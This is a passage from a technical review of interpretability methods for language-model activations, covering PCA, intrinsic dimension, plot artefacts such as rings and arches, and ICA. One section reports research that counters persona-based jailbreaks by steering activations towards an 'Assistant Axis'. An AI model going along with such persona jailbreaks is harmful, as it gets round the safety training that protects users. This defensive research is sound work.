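| Final | 0.2 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 99.4% | 1.1 |
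| Final | 0.6 | 49.5% | 76.8% | 98.1% | 2.7 |

The participation ratio of 2.4 is close to the belief triangle's two dimensions, but it was measured on the activations after attention, which have a different shape. In the final activations of the same model, the ratio is only 1.1. The correct next-token probabilities in Mess3 depend on both dimensions of the belief, so a model that predicts well must use at least one direction outside the first component, within the remaining 3.8% of the variance. The first component may largely reflect something other than the belief, such as a token's position in the sequence.

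PCA of one layer can also miss the beliefs. Shai and colleagues trained a second model on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token and differ only in what they imply about later ones. The researchers could not recover the beliefs well from any single layer, but could from the concatenated activations of all layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely followed distances between the true ones (R² of 0.95), and followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² of 0.31).

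These processes have only three to five states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect the beliefs needed for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a large model could hold them only in compressed form.

### Separate subspaces for independent factors

One way to compress beliefs is to divide them into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so the 433-token vocabulary gave no sign that there were five processes. Each process has a three-dimensional latent state that varies in two dimensions. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10.

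PCA can distinguish the joint representation from the separate one by the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance. The researchers calculated that the joint representation would need 135 components and the separate one 10. A four-layer Transformer with 120 dimensions needed about 100 components before training and 11 afterwards. A larger model with 480 dimensions, enough for the full joint representation, gave similar results.

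The count does not show which directions belong to which process, and PCA of the full sample may mix directions from different processes. To separate them, the researchers varied the output of one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, and ran PCA on the resulting activations. The five sets needed 14 dimensions in total when analysed separately and 12 when pooled. The two numbers would have been equal if the subspaces had been exactly orthogonal, so the small difference means that the subspaces overlapped only slightly. This test requires knowing the processes and controlling them one at a time, which is rarely possible with natural text.

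The models tended to represent a separate belief about each process, even when separate beliefs were not enough for the best possible prediction. When the researchers replaced some tokens at random, the best possible predictor had to track correlations between the processes. Models trained on these data still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed at about ten when there was little noise, but later used more dimensions when there was more. A low dimension count can therefore reflect a stage of training at which the model is still discarding useful information.

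### The main direction among personas

No theory predicts the components for a large chat model, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to study the characters that such models can play. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, every model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 responses.

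A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model had fully adopted the role or still identified itself as an AI. For each group with at least ten responses, the researchers averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all response tokens. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Explaining 70% of their variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. For comparison, 400 vectors of evenly spread noise with several thousand dimensions would need more than 200.

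The first component ran from fantastical characters, such as bard, ghost and leviathan, to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The roles' positions along it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default Assistant lay almost at the end of this component but nearer the middle of the others. Later components were harder to name and less similar across models.

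The design may have strengthened this result, because a role could contribute one vector for responses in which the model fully adopted it and another for responses in which it still called itself an AI. That difference is close to the distinction the researchers read into the first component. However, they found a similar leading component in a separate analysis of 240 character traits, with traits such as "calm" and "methodical" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

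The researchers also fed the chat version's responses to the base version of Gemma, which was not trained as an assistant. The leading components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93. This suggests that the direction exists before chat training, although some of the similarity may come from using the same texts.

For most interventions, Lu and colleagues used what they call the Assistant Axis, a difference in means that points from the average fully adopted role to the default Assistant. Its cosine similarity to the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They report that the first component worked equally well in the interventions, but they recommend the difference in means because another model's first component may capture a different distinction.

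Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to claim to be the character they were playing. At high strengths, Llama and Gemma switched to a mystical, theatrical style. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a persona. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time.

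The researchers also tested a milder intervention that changes an activation only if it falls too far from the Assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest permitted score. If τ is 5 and an activation scores 3, the formula adds 2v to raise the score to 5. An activation that scores above 5 stays the same. Applying this formula to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

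These interventions show that the direction affects behaviour, which PCA alone could not establish, but not that a persona consists of only a few dimensions. Averaging over many responses removes most of the variation in content and wording, and in 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of the persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance.

### From dimensions of variance to dimensions of use

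A single massive activation or differences in vector length can cause a few principal components to explain a large share of the variance in hidden states, and neither makes a model easier to understand. Researchers still sometimes treat concentrated variance as a good sign in itself. Miller-Golub and colleagues, for example, measure how interpretable a language model's representations are by the share of variance that the first five components of the final hidden states explain.

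The effect of a direction on the output depends on its variance and on how much later weights scale it. If a direction has a variance of 800 and the next matrix multiplies it by 0.1, it contributes a variance of 8 to the result. If another direction has a variance of 1 and the matrix multiplies it by 10, it contributes 100. PCA of the activations would still rank the first direction far above the second.

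In an informal experiment posted on an internet forum, an independent researcher tested how many residual-stream directions Llama 3 8B needs. The researcher collected the residual-stream vectors of a short text from all layers in one matrix, computed its SVD, and ran the model on the text again with its residual stream projected onto the n leading directions. The model assigned the text as high a probability as it did without the projection only when n reached 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions. When restricted to those 1,886 directions, the model generated text on a related subject but with broken grammar.

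The experiment suggests that directions with little spread can matter for prediction. The figure of 1,886 is much less certain, because it comes from one text and one model. The criterion was also strict, and one that allowed a small loss in accuracy might have been met with far fewer directions. Pooling the layers may also have raised the number, because the longer vectors of late layers dominate the leading directions, and directions that early layers need could rank low.

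The researcher also looked for directions that only some texts use. Among four texts, each pair shared about as many dimensions as two random subspaces of the same sizes would. In a sample of more than a thousand texts generated by the model, every direction was used by at least half of the texts. This is evidence against directions reserved for one subject, but only among directions selected this way. Most of the generated texts were mathematical exercises, and the method counted a direction as used or unused, regardless of how much it contributed.

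### Local intrinsic dimension

PCA can also overstate the number of dimensions, because it describes data only with straight directions. For example, a single number, t, determines every point on the curve with coordinates cos(t), sin(t), cos(2t), sin(2t) and so on up to cos(50t) and sin(50t). But if t is spread evenly over a full turn, all 100 coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so the participation ratio is 100 and PCA needs 95 components to explain 95% of the variance.

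The intrinsic dimension of this curve is 1. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions that can describe the data with minimal loss of information. PCA therefore tends to overestimate the intrinsic dimension of activations on a curved surface, as *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) notes in its analysis of encoded text.

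Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. If points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, doubling the radius around one of them multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵈ. The distances to the nearest neighbours therefore become more similar as the dimension increases. The TwoNN method compares only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In one dimension, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but in ten dimensions it is only about 7% farther.

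Another common estimator uses k neighbours. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it with k = 20 to hidden states from 50 school mathematics problems:

d̂ = 1 / average of log(rₖ / rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is the distance from a hidden state to its j-th nearest neighbour, and the average runs over all hidden states and all j from 1 to k − 1. The sample had at most 30 tokens per problem, and so no more than 1,500 hidden states per layer. Such estimators tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high, because a small sample cannot fill the space.

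The choice of neighbours also affects what the result means. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) measures the dimension around each word from the 100 most similar word representations in the same story. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) uses only the hidden state of each text's last token, so each neighbour comes from a different text. The first paper measures variation within a story and the second measures variation between texts, so their values are not comparable even for the same model.

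An intervention may need more than a few fixed directions even when the intrinsic dimension is low. On the curve with 100 coordinates, changing t by less than 3 degrees turns the curve's direction by a right angle. A steering vector that follows the curve at one point would therefore push a nearby point off it.

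## When is a pattern in a low-dimensional plot an artefact?

An arch, spiral or ring in a plot of the first few principal components can reflect how a model represents time or numbers, but PCA also produces smooth curves from a path of random steps. To interpret a plot, an analyst has to know what the method would produce from data without meaningful structure.

### Curves from random steps

In a random walk, each point is the previous point plus a random step with a mean of zero:

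xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA returns for a random walk of n steps in a space with many more than n dimensions. They wanted to understand plots of a network's parameters during training, but the derivation applies to any running sum of random steps.

PCA scores depend only on the dot products between the points. With so many dimensions, independent steps are almost at right angles to each other. If each step has a length of about 1, the dot product of xₛ and xₜ is therefore roughly the number of steps the two points share, which is the smaller of s and t. The inverse of this table of dot products has 2 on its diagonal (except in one corner), −1 next to the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a sequence of numbers by this inverse measures how sharply the sequence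 bends at each position. Cosine waves keep their shape under this operation and change only in size, so they are its eigenvectors. After centring, the scores on component k follow

scoreₖ(t) = sₖ √(2/n) cos(πkt/n), with sₖ² ≈ n²/(π²k²)

where sₖ is the k-th singular value. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, component k holds a share of (6/π²)/k² of the variance. This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 89% for the first five together, even if every dimension is equally active. The participation ratio is only 2.5, so a low ratio does not show that a process has few dimensions.

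The second component completes two half-cycles while the first completes one. Since cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which looks like an arch. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results very closely matched the predicted curves. If the steps also have a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as they do without drift.

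PCA can also find waves in data that has no cycles and does not come from random steps. Shinn (2023) called these waves "phantom oscillations". They arise when the similarity between two observations depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space. For example, a bump that moves once across a row of sensors never repeats, but its leading components look like waves. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, describe the typical signs: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, take Shinn's result as a warning that a simple, intuitive pattern can mislead.

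### A token's path through the layers

The residual stream is a running sum, so a random walk is a fair null baseline for plots of a token's path through the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (*Transformer Dynamics*, 2025) plotted such paths for Llama 3.1 8B, recording the last token's hidden state before every attention and MLP block for 1,000 text samples. Each path therefore had 64 points in 4,096 dimensions, which easily meets the condition of many more dimensions than steps.

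In the plane of the first two components, the average path was a curve, and the researchers describe the dynamics as "remarkably low-dimensional". But a single random walk would also be curved and would have about 76% of its variance in two dimensions. The agreement between texts is more informative, because independent random walks would not share a plane. It shows that the blocks add similar vectors to different texts. It doesn't show that the shape of the path has a function, because some of what the blocks add may be nearly constant.

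Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate of the hidden state against its rate of change across the layers. The resulting lines made 10.7 turns on average, compared with about zero after the researchers shuffled the layers. However, lines in such a plot tend to turn clockwise whatever the data, because a point moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the value is rising, and left in the lower half, where it is falling. A random walk of 64 values with independent Gaussian steps of equal variance would make about 11 turns on average, if the rate of change is half the difference between the two neighbouring values, so random steps would produce about as many turns as the paper reports. Shuffling the layers is too weak a comparison because it destroys the continuity that any running sum has.

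The researchers also intervened on the model by replacing the hidden state at a chosen layer with a point from a grid on the plane, then letting the model continue. In a random walk, the steps do not depend on the current position, so a displaced path would run parallel to the original and never return. Paths displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to move back towards the original course, whereas those displaced at layers 0 and 31 often ended far from it. This suggests that the middle layers' updates depend on the current state and partly cancel the displacement.

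However, the experiment used only one prompt, and each replacement erased everything outside the two plotted components. The displaced states therefore lacked most of the information about the text, so their return may only show how the blocks respond to an unusual input. The researchers compared positions in the plane, which does not show whether the model's predictions recovered. They suggest adding noise or exchanging activations between texts as more realistic tests.

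### Why weekdays and months form rings

A ring is harder to produce by chance than an arch. In a random walk, the first component has four times the variance of the second, and the two ends lie far apart. A ring needs two components with equal variance and ends that meet.

The points must also be in the right order. Seven points can be ordered around a ring in 360 ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so randomly placed weekdays would appear in calendar order in one plot out of 360. For the twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million. If an analyst looks through all ten pairs of the first five components, the chance of finding the weekdays in order in at least one plot rises to as much as one in 36.

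In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found rings for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar SAE components, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and tested whether the result could be split into simpler, lower-dimensional features. They also intervened on the rings in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that these models use the rings to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

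Whether such a ring exists in the text, whether it exists in the model's activations and whether the model computes with it are separate questions. For months, the text itself contains a ring. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measured how often words occur near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities, their association is approximately

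log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

For two months, this number depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so in a table of all twelve months, each row is the row above shifted by one place. If the dot products of a set of vectors form such a table, the vectors' principal components are sines and cosines. Each sine has a cosine with the same frequency and variance, and plotting the two against each other gives a circle. The pair with the lowest frequency has the most variance, so it appears first.

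The months form a closed curve because December is next to January, but the mathematics closely resembles that of phantom oscillations. Karkada and colleagues predict an open curve for historical years, because these have a beginning and an end. If the association between years fades slowly with distance, the predicted formulas approach the cosines and 1/k² variances of a random walk. An arch of years in a plot may then show only that nearby years occur in similar contexts.

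In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the circle without using a neural network. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of a Wikipedia dataset, kept only the columns for the twelve months and applied PCA.

Karkada and colleagues removed every month–month association from their table and then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months (excluding "May", which has other meanings) still formed a circle in the correct order, so the pattern does not depend only on sentences that mention two months. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others, which is enough to restore the order. The researchers found similar shapes in the activations of large language models, but their proofs apply only to the simpler word vectors.

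### A ring or seven separate places?

Drawing a circle through the days of the week in a plot suggests that every position on it has a meaning, including those between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues reported that these circles reflect a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and found seven separate states arranged in a circle.

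In one test, researchers collected 49,678 web excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a random third of the excerpts to find the weekday subspace and analysed the rest within it. The activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. Because they had fitted the subspace on different excerpts, overfitting to a particular sample cannot easily explain the clusters.

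In a separate test of sensitivity, the researchers put each weekday into the same short template sentences and averaged its activations across them. They drew a smooth curve through the seven averages and moved a layer-2 activation along it in equal steps. The activations in later layers and the output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. The change was smoother when they did the same at layer 28, close to the output, which may explain why earlier work on late layers supported a continuous ring.

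The researchers also tested whether positions between days represent the time of day, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first principal component mostly varied with the time of day, and the next two contained the weekday ring. The weekday plane contained only 0.2% of the variation between the average activations for different hours. Clock times shifted activations towards the previous or next day by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

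In prompts that asked for a time, moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. Moving it the same distance outside the ring, along the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

The clusters are less surprising given that every excerpt ended in one of the seven day names, so there was little reason to expect activations between the clusters. The experiments on time and sensitivity are stronger evidence against a continuous ring, because they test whether the positions between clusters have the effects expected if the ring were continuous.

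### Does the model compute with the ring?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six places around its ring of months.

Their main evidence comes from transferring parts of activations between prompts. At layer 18, they copied the part of the activation that carries the result from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It also distinguished between 3 and 15, although both correspond to March and would have the same position on a ring of twelve months. The transferred representation must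 therefore contain the sum itself.

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the ring directly, with probes on the top five principal components. They found it at the token that names the day or month, but not reliably at the final token until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two inputs there by layer 18. Such a probe can fit a ring very easily, because with five weights and a constant for each coordinate it could reproduce almost any arrangement of seven average activations. Its failure at layer 18 is useful because it shows that the probe does not find a ring in every set of activations.

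These results do not necessarily contradict the intervention by Engels and colleagues. Moving an activation to another place on the ring can change the day the model adds to, and any method of addition will then give a different answer. The intervention shows that the ring encodes the day, but not that the model adds by moving around the ring.

Other networks do compute with a circle, even when none exists in their data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, using uncorrelated inputs. The network still learned sine and cosine values for each number. Its accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only the directions for these values, and 3% when they removed only those directions.

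### What a plot of the leading components leaves out

The mismatch between a direction's variance and its effect on the output is partly systematic. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute several features and compared how strongly the networks represented each one. Simpler features and those the networks learned earlier tended to take up more of the variance, even when the networks had learned all the features equally well. In 2025 Lampinen and colleagues showed that this bias can distort the conclusions researchers draw from PCA and other common analyses.

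Suppose a network represents a simple yes-or-no feature as +3 or −3 along one direction and a complex one as +1 or −1 along another. If both answers are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the simple feature accounts for 90% of the total. With several simple features, a two-dimensional plot might not show the complex one, even if the output depends on it as much as on the simple ones.

A shape can also disappear because the representation has improved. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of words into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the lists. With few dimensions, the networks arranged the months in order around a ring. With more dimensions, the ring disappeared and the vectors for the months became nearly orthogonal, because each month no longer had to share directions with its neighbours. Roman numerals still showed an ordered pattern with the same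 number of dimensions.

### t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP

PCA plots keep straight lines straight, but many published maps of activations come from methods that do not. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane so that these probabilities stay similar. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. PaCMAP (pairwise controlled manifold approximation) also uses pairs at intermediate distances, mainly early on, to preserve more of the overall arrangement.

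t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP are designed to keep close neighbours together, at the expense of other distances. t-SNE adjusts its scale to the density around each point, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. The gaps between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots don't reliably reflect the original distances. Both methods can also break a continuous cloud into separate clumps, especially when they are set to use few neighbours. PaCMAP usually preserves the large-scale layout better, but no two-dimensional plot can preserve all distances in a high-dimensional space.

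If the same clusters appear under all three methods, the details of one algorithm probably did not cause them. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations, because all three methods start from nearest neighbours in the same table. A few massive activations or differences in vector length could change those neighbours and distort all three plots in the same way. Comparing distances within and between the clusters before any projection is a direct check.

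Another approach is to keep the method fixed and change the model. Prieto and colleagues applied UMAP to the word vectors of their compression networks. Words formed distinct clusters by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. The distinct clusters returned at 800 dimensions when the researchers added weight decay, which penalises large weights. UMAP may have exaggerated the gaps in each plot, but it does not explain why the clusters weakened and then returned.

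### How to check a pattern

An analyst can fit the components on one half of the data and project the other half onto them. The best split depends on the pattern. For clusters of words, the halves should contain different texts, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues. For a path through the layers, splitting by text tests only whether different texts follow the same path. Fitting on the early layers and projecting the late ones tests the path's shape better. The later steps of a random walk are almost at right angles to the earlier ones, so its second half would hardly move in the plot.

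The analyst can also project reference points that were not used to fit the projection. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used PCA to plot how the predictions of small Transformers changed during training, then added the predictions of two ideal solutions, one general and one specialised to the training tasks. Some paths bent towards the general solution before they approached the specialised one. In these models, errors on new tasks fell and then rose, which also supports the interpretation that the models moved towards the general solution first, without relying on the shape of the curve.

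PCA ignores the order of the rows, so shuffling the layers moves none of the points on a path and changes only the lines between them. A better test is to shuffle the updates that the blocks add, sum them again in the new order and repeat the PCA. If the same arch appears, it does not depend on the order in which the model made the updates. For a ring of weekdays, the analyst can shuffle the names of the days and count how often an equally good ring appears.

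For a path through the layers, the analyst can also simulate random walks with the same number of steps, the same step lengths and a similar spread across dimensions. The step lengths need to match because Fernando and Guitchounts found that the updates grow in later layers. Any difference between the real path and the simulated ones can suggest what to investigate. Kitouni and colleagues, for example, found that the leading components of a network trained on nuclear physics separated even numbers from odd ones. Smooth data would not produce this split, because the split puts neighbouring numbers on opposite sides.

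Kitouni and colleagues also ran their networks with only the leading components, and a fairly small number of these preserved most of the accuracy. This shows that the components contain information the network needs, but the curve they form in a plot may still be an artefact. In a smooth sequence, the leading components hold most of the variance, and therefore much of the information, even if their wave-like shape has no meaning.

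## What does independent component analysis find?

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which the activations have an unusually shaped distribution, regardless of how widely they spread. If a concept occurs in only a few tokens, the scores along its direction should be close to zero for most tokens and very large for a few, which is the kind of distribution ICA looks for. Researchers long treated ICA as a weak baseline for language models, but Liu and Han reported in June 2026 that it finds readable components in three of them.

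### Why uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Two quantities are uncorrelated if they have no linear relationship. They are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², then x and y are uncorrelated but not independent, because x determines y.

PCA only makes the coefficients uncorrelated. Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation then whitens the data, so every direction has a variance of one. If Z is the whitened table and O is any rotation, the covariance of ZO is OᵀIO, which equals the identity matrix I. Every rotation therefore leaves the variances and correlations unchanged, so choosing one requires other information.

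ICA gets this information by assuming that each activation is a weighted sum of independent sources. A mixture of independent sources is usually closer to a Gaussian distribution than the sources themselves. If the sources have variance one and excess kurtosis κ₁, κ₂ and so on, a mixture with weights w₁, w₂, …, whose squares add up to one, has excess kurtosis

κ = w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + …

For example, take two independent sources with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Each has a variance of one and an excess kurtosis of 3. In an equal mixture, both squared weights are 1/2, so the excess kurtosis is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5. Every other mixture has an excess kurtosis between 1.5 and 3, so a search for the highest kurtosis returns the two sources. PCA can't find them because it uses only the variance, which is one in every direction, even though the contours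 of the distribution are diamonds with their corners on the source axes.

The recovered sources have no fixed sign, scale or order. At most one source can be Gaussian, because two Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud with no axes to recover. ICA only rotates a space of d dimensions, so it returns at most d components. If a model stores more than d concepts, ICA must miss some or mix them together.

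Real concepts may not be independent. Legal vocabulary and formal style, for instance, tend to occur together. Whitening forces the coefficients to be uncorrelated in the sample, so ICA cannot recover two correlated concepts exactly. It still returns a full set of components when the independence assumption fails, and it does not flag the failure.

### FastICA step by step

FastICA works as follows:

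1. Subtract the mean from the activations and whiten them.
2. Choose m random directions at right angles to each other.
3. Update each direction w, using averages over all whitened activations z: w ← average of z·g(w·z) − w × average of g′(w·z).
4. Make the directions orthogonal and of length one again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the directions stop moving.

The function g determines how the algorithm measures non-Gaussianity. With g(u) = u³ it uses kurtosis, and in the Laplace example each update then cubes the weight of each source, up to a common factor. Starting from (0.8, 0.6), the weights become (0.92, 0.39), then (0.997, 0.075), then (1.000, 0.0004), so the search has found the first source after three updates.

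Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so a few extreme scores can dominate it. Liu and Han instead use the log-cosh function, which has slope g(u) = tanh(u) and grows only linearly for large scores.

Programs usually measure how far a direction moves in each round as one minus the absolute cosine between its old and new positions. An example in CRAN's *Package 'fastICA'*, the manual for an R implementation, sets the tolerance at 0.0001 and the limit at 200 rounds. Liu and Han use the same tolerance, which corresponds to a turn of about 0.8 degrees per round.

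Each ICA component has two vectors, one for reading its coefficient from an activation and one for adding the component to an activation. If the model adds s₁ units of (1,0) and s₂ units of (1,1), the activation is (s₁ + s₂, s₂), and subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives s₁. The reading vector for the first source is therefore (1,−1), although the model adds that source along (1,0). PCA uses the same vector for both because its components are orthogonal.

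### ICA as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

ICA's poor reputation among interpretability researchers goes back to early work on SAEs. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023) compared several sets of directions in the MLP activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each direction from the texts that activated it most, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict activations on other texts. Each direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The SAE components beat every alternative, and the ICA directions did no better than single neurons.

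Liu and Han blame such results partly on the software. An early SAE paper used the ordinary scikit-learn version of FastICA, which they say often fails to converge on language-model activations. This is plausible, but they tested the residual streams of other models and used other measures, so it is still unclear whether a better fit would have changed the result for Pythia.

ICA is also still used as a baseline outside language modelling. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs reconstructed vectors computed from satellite images more accurately than ICA with the same number of active components. However, ICA had to use the same few components for every pixel, while the SAEs could choose different ones for each pixel. The result shows that ICA is poor at sparse reconstruction, which it is not designed for, but it is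 little evidence about whether ICA's components are meaningful.

### Did the components converge?

Liu and Han fitted ICA separately to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using samples of one million token positions. By comparison, they report that each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They also fitted ICA to the models' token embeddings. No independent group appears to have published a replication or a detailed reply by early October 2026.

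They made two main changes to get the algorithm to converge. They divided each activation by its length, and they accepted a layer that failed the usual convergence test if at least 95% of its components had stopped changing. If a layer failed this looser test too, they halved the number of components and tried again. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed.

| Activations per layer | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, normalised | Looser rule, raw | Looser rule, normalised |
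|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the number from 2 to 10. At 100,000, normalisation made no difference.

The looser rule can admit up to 38 unsettled components in a layer with 768. Liu and Han keep and flag these components, but they drew the sample for their main labelling study only from converged ones. According to the theory, one possible reason some components never settle is that several sources are nearly Gaussian, so hardly anything distinguishes one rotation of them from another.

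Convergence is a weak test. With 1,000 activations, barely more than the number of dimensions, nine normalised layers passed the strict rule, one more than with a million. The algorithm had settled on a solution, but a different sample might have produced a different one. Icasso, a procedure described in stabilized-ica's *User Guide*, tests this more directly by repeating the fit and grouping the components that recur.

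The released fits are also worth checking for convergence before use. The ICA Lens model card for GPT-2 lists all 768 components and exactly 20 rounds for each of the 12 layers. The card for Gemma lists exactly 50 rounds for each of its 26 layers. Using the same number of rounds in every layer of a model suggests a fixed limit rather than a convergence test. By comparison, the 12 normalised GPT-2 layers in the experiment with a million activations took an average of 228 rounds under the looser rule. The cards do not list which components had converged.

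### Are high-kurtosis directions special?

In all three models, the ICA directions had much higher excess kurtosis than random directions, which were close to Gaussian. Directions from public SAEs lay in between. Liu and Han treat the SAE result as a clue that useful directions tend to be non-Gaussian, since the SAEs were not trained to maximise kurtosis.

The high values for ICA are less informative because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The random directions are also an easy comparison, because a random direction looks Gaussian even if every source has heavy tails. By the mixture formula, an equal mixture of 768 Laplace sources has an excess kurtosis of only 0.004.

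A search can also find non-Gaussian directions in pure noise. In a million rows of Gaussian noise with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a direction pointing at one row gives that row a score of about 48, and the fourth power of that score alone raises the excess kurtosis to about 5. Log-cosh gives such a row much less weight, so FastICA would probably not choose this direction. Running ICA on noise of the same size would still be a fairer baseline than random directions.

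The comparison also puts SAEs at a disadvantage because it uses ICA's reading vectors but the SAEs' decoder directions, which are writing vectors. An SAE computes its coefficients with separate weights and sets most of them to zero, which usually makes their distribution far more heavy-tailed than that of a plain projection. The results therefore do not show that ICA's coefficients are more selective than an SAE's.

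### What the labels describe

To test whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. For each one, an expert annotator examined the highest-scoring texts, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate the component. The annotator labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence. The other 8 remained unclear.

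One GPT-2 component was labelled "gaming language". At one token in a sentence with advice about fighting a dragon in a video game, it scored 21.5, the highest absolute score of any component. In a sentence that had the same structure but was about leaving before dinner, it scored 0.16 and ranked 634th. Tests like this are better evidence than a list of top examples because they can show that a label is wrong.

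A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The second expert had seen the original labels, so the two judgements were not fully independent.

Liu and Han report no labels for random or PCA directions, so it is hard to know how much of the success rate is due to ICA. The highest-scoring texts for an arbitrary direction may also have something in common, and a patient annotator may find a description that fits. A stronger study would mix ICA, PCA and random directions and hide their origin from the annotators.

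The published table of labels contains some evidence that non-Gaussianity matters. Six of the eight unclear components had an excess kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2, whereas no high-confidence component was below 1.2. ICA returns a fixed number of components even if there are fewer clearly non-Gaussian directions, and the remaining components seem to be the hardest to label.

Liu and Han also used the components to follow the word "bank" through a paragraph. In GPT-2's embeddings, all four occurrences had identical coefficients. In later layers, the word "bank" in a sentence about depositing a check scored highly on components for finance and investment, while "grassy bank" activated components for water, places and sitting. The last occurrence was in the phrase "then a bank of earth", but its components still included finance. GPT-2 had not yet processed "of earth" at that point, and the preceding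 words described a bank with counters and vaults.

### Does ICA favour single-word detectors?

Kurtosis favours rare events. If a component is on for a fraction p of tokens and off for the rest, its excess kurtosis is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6

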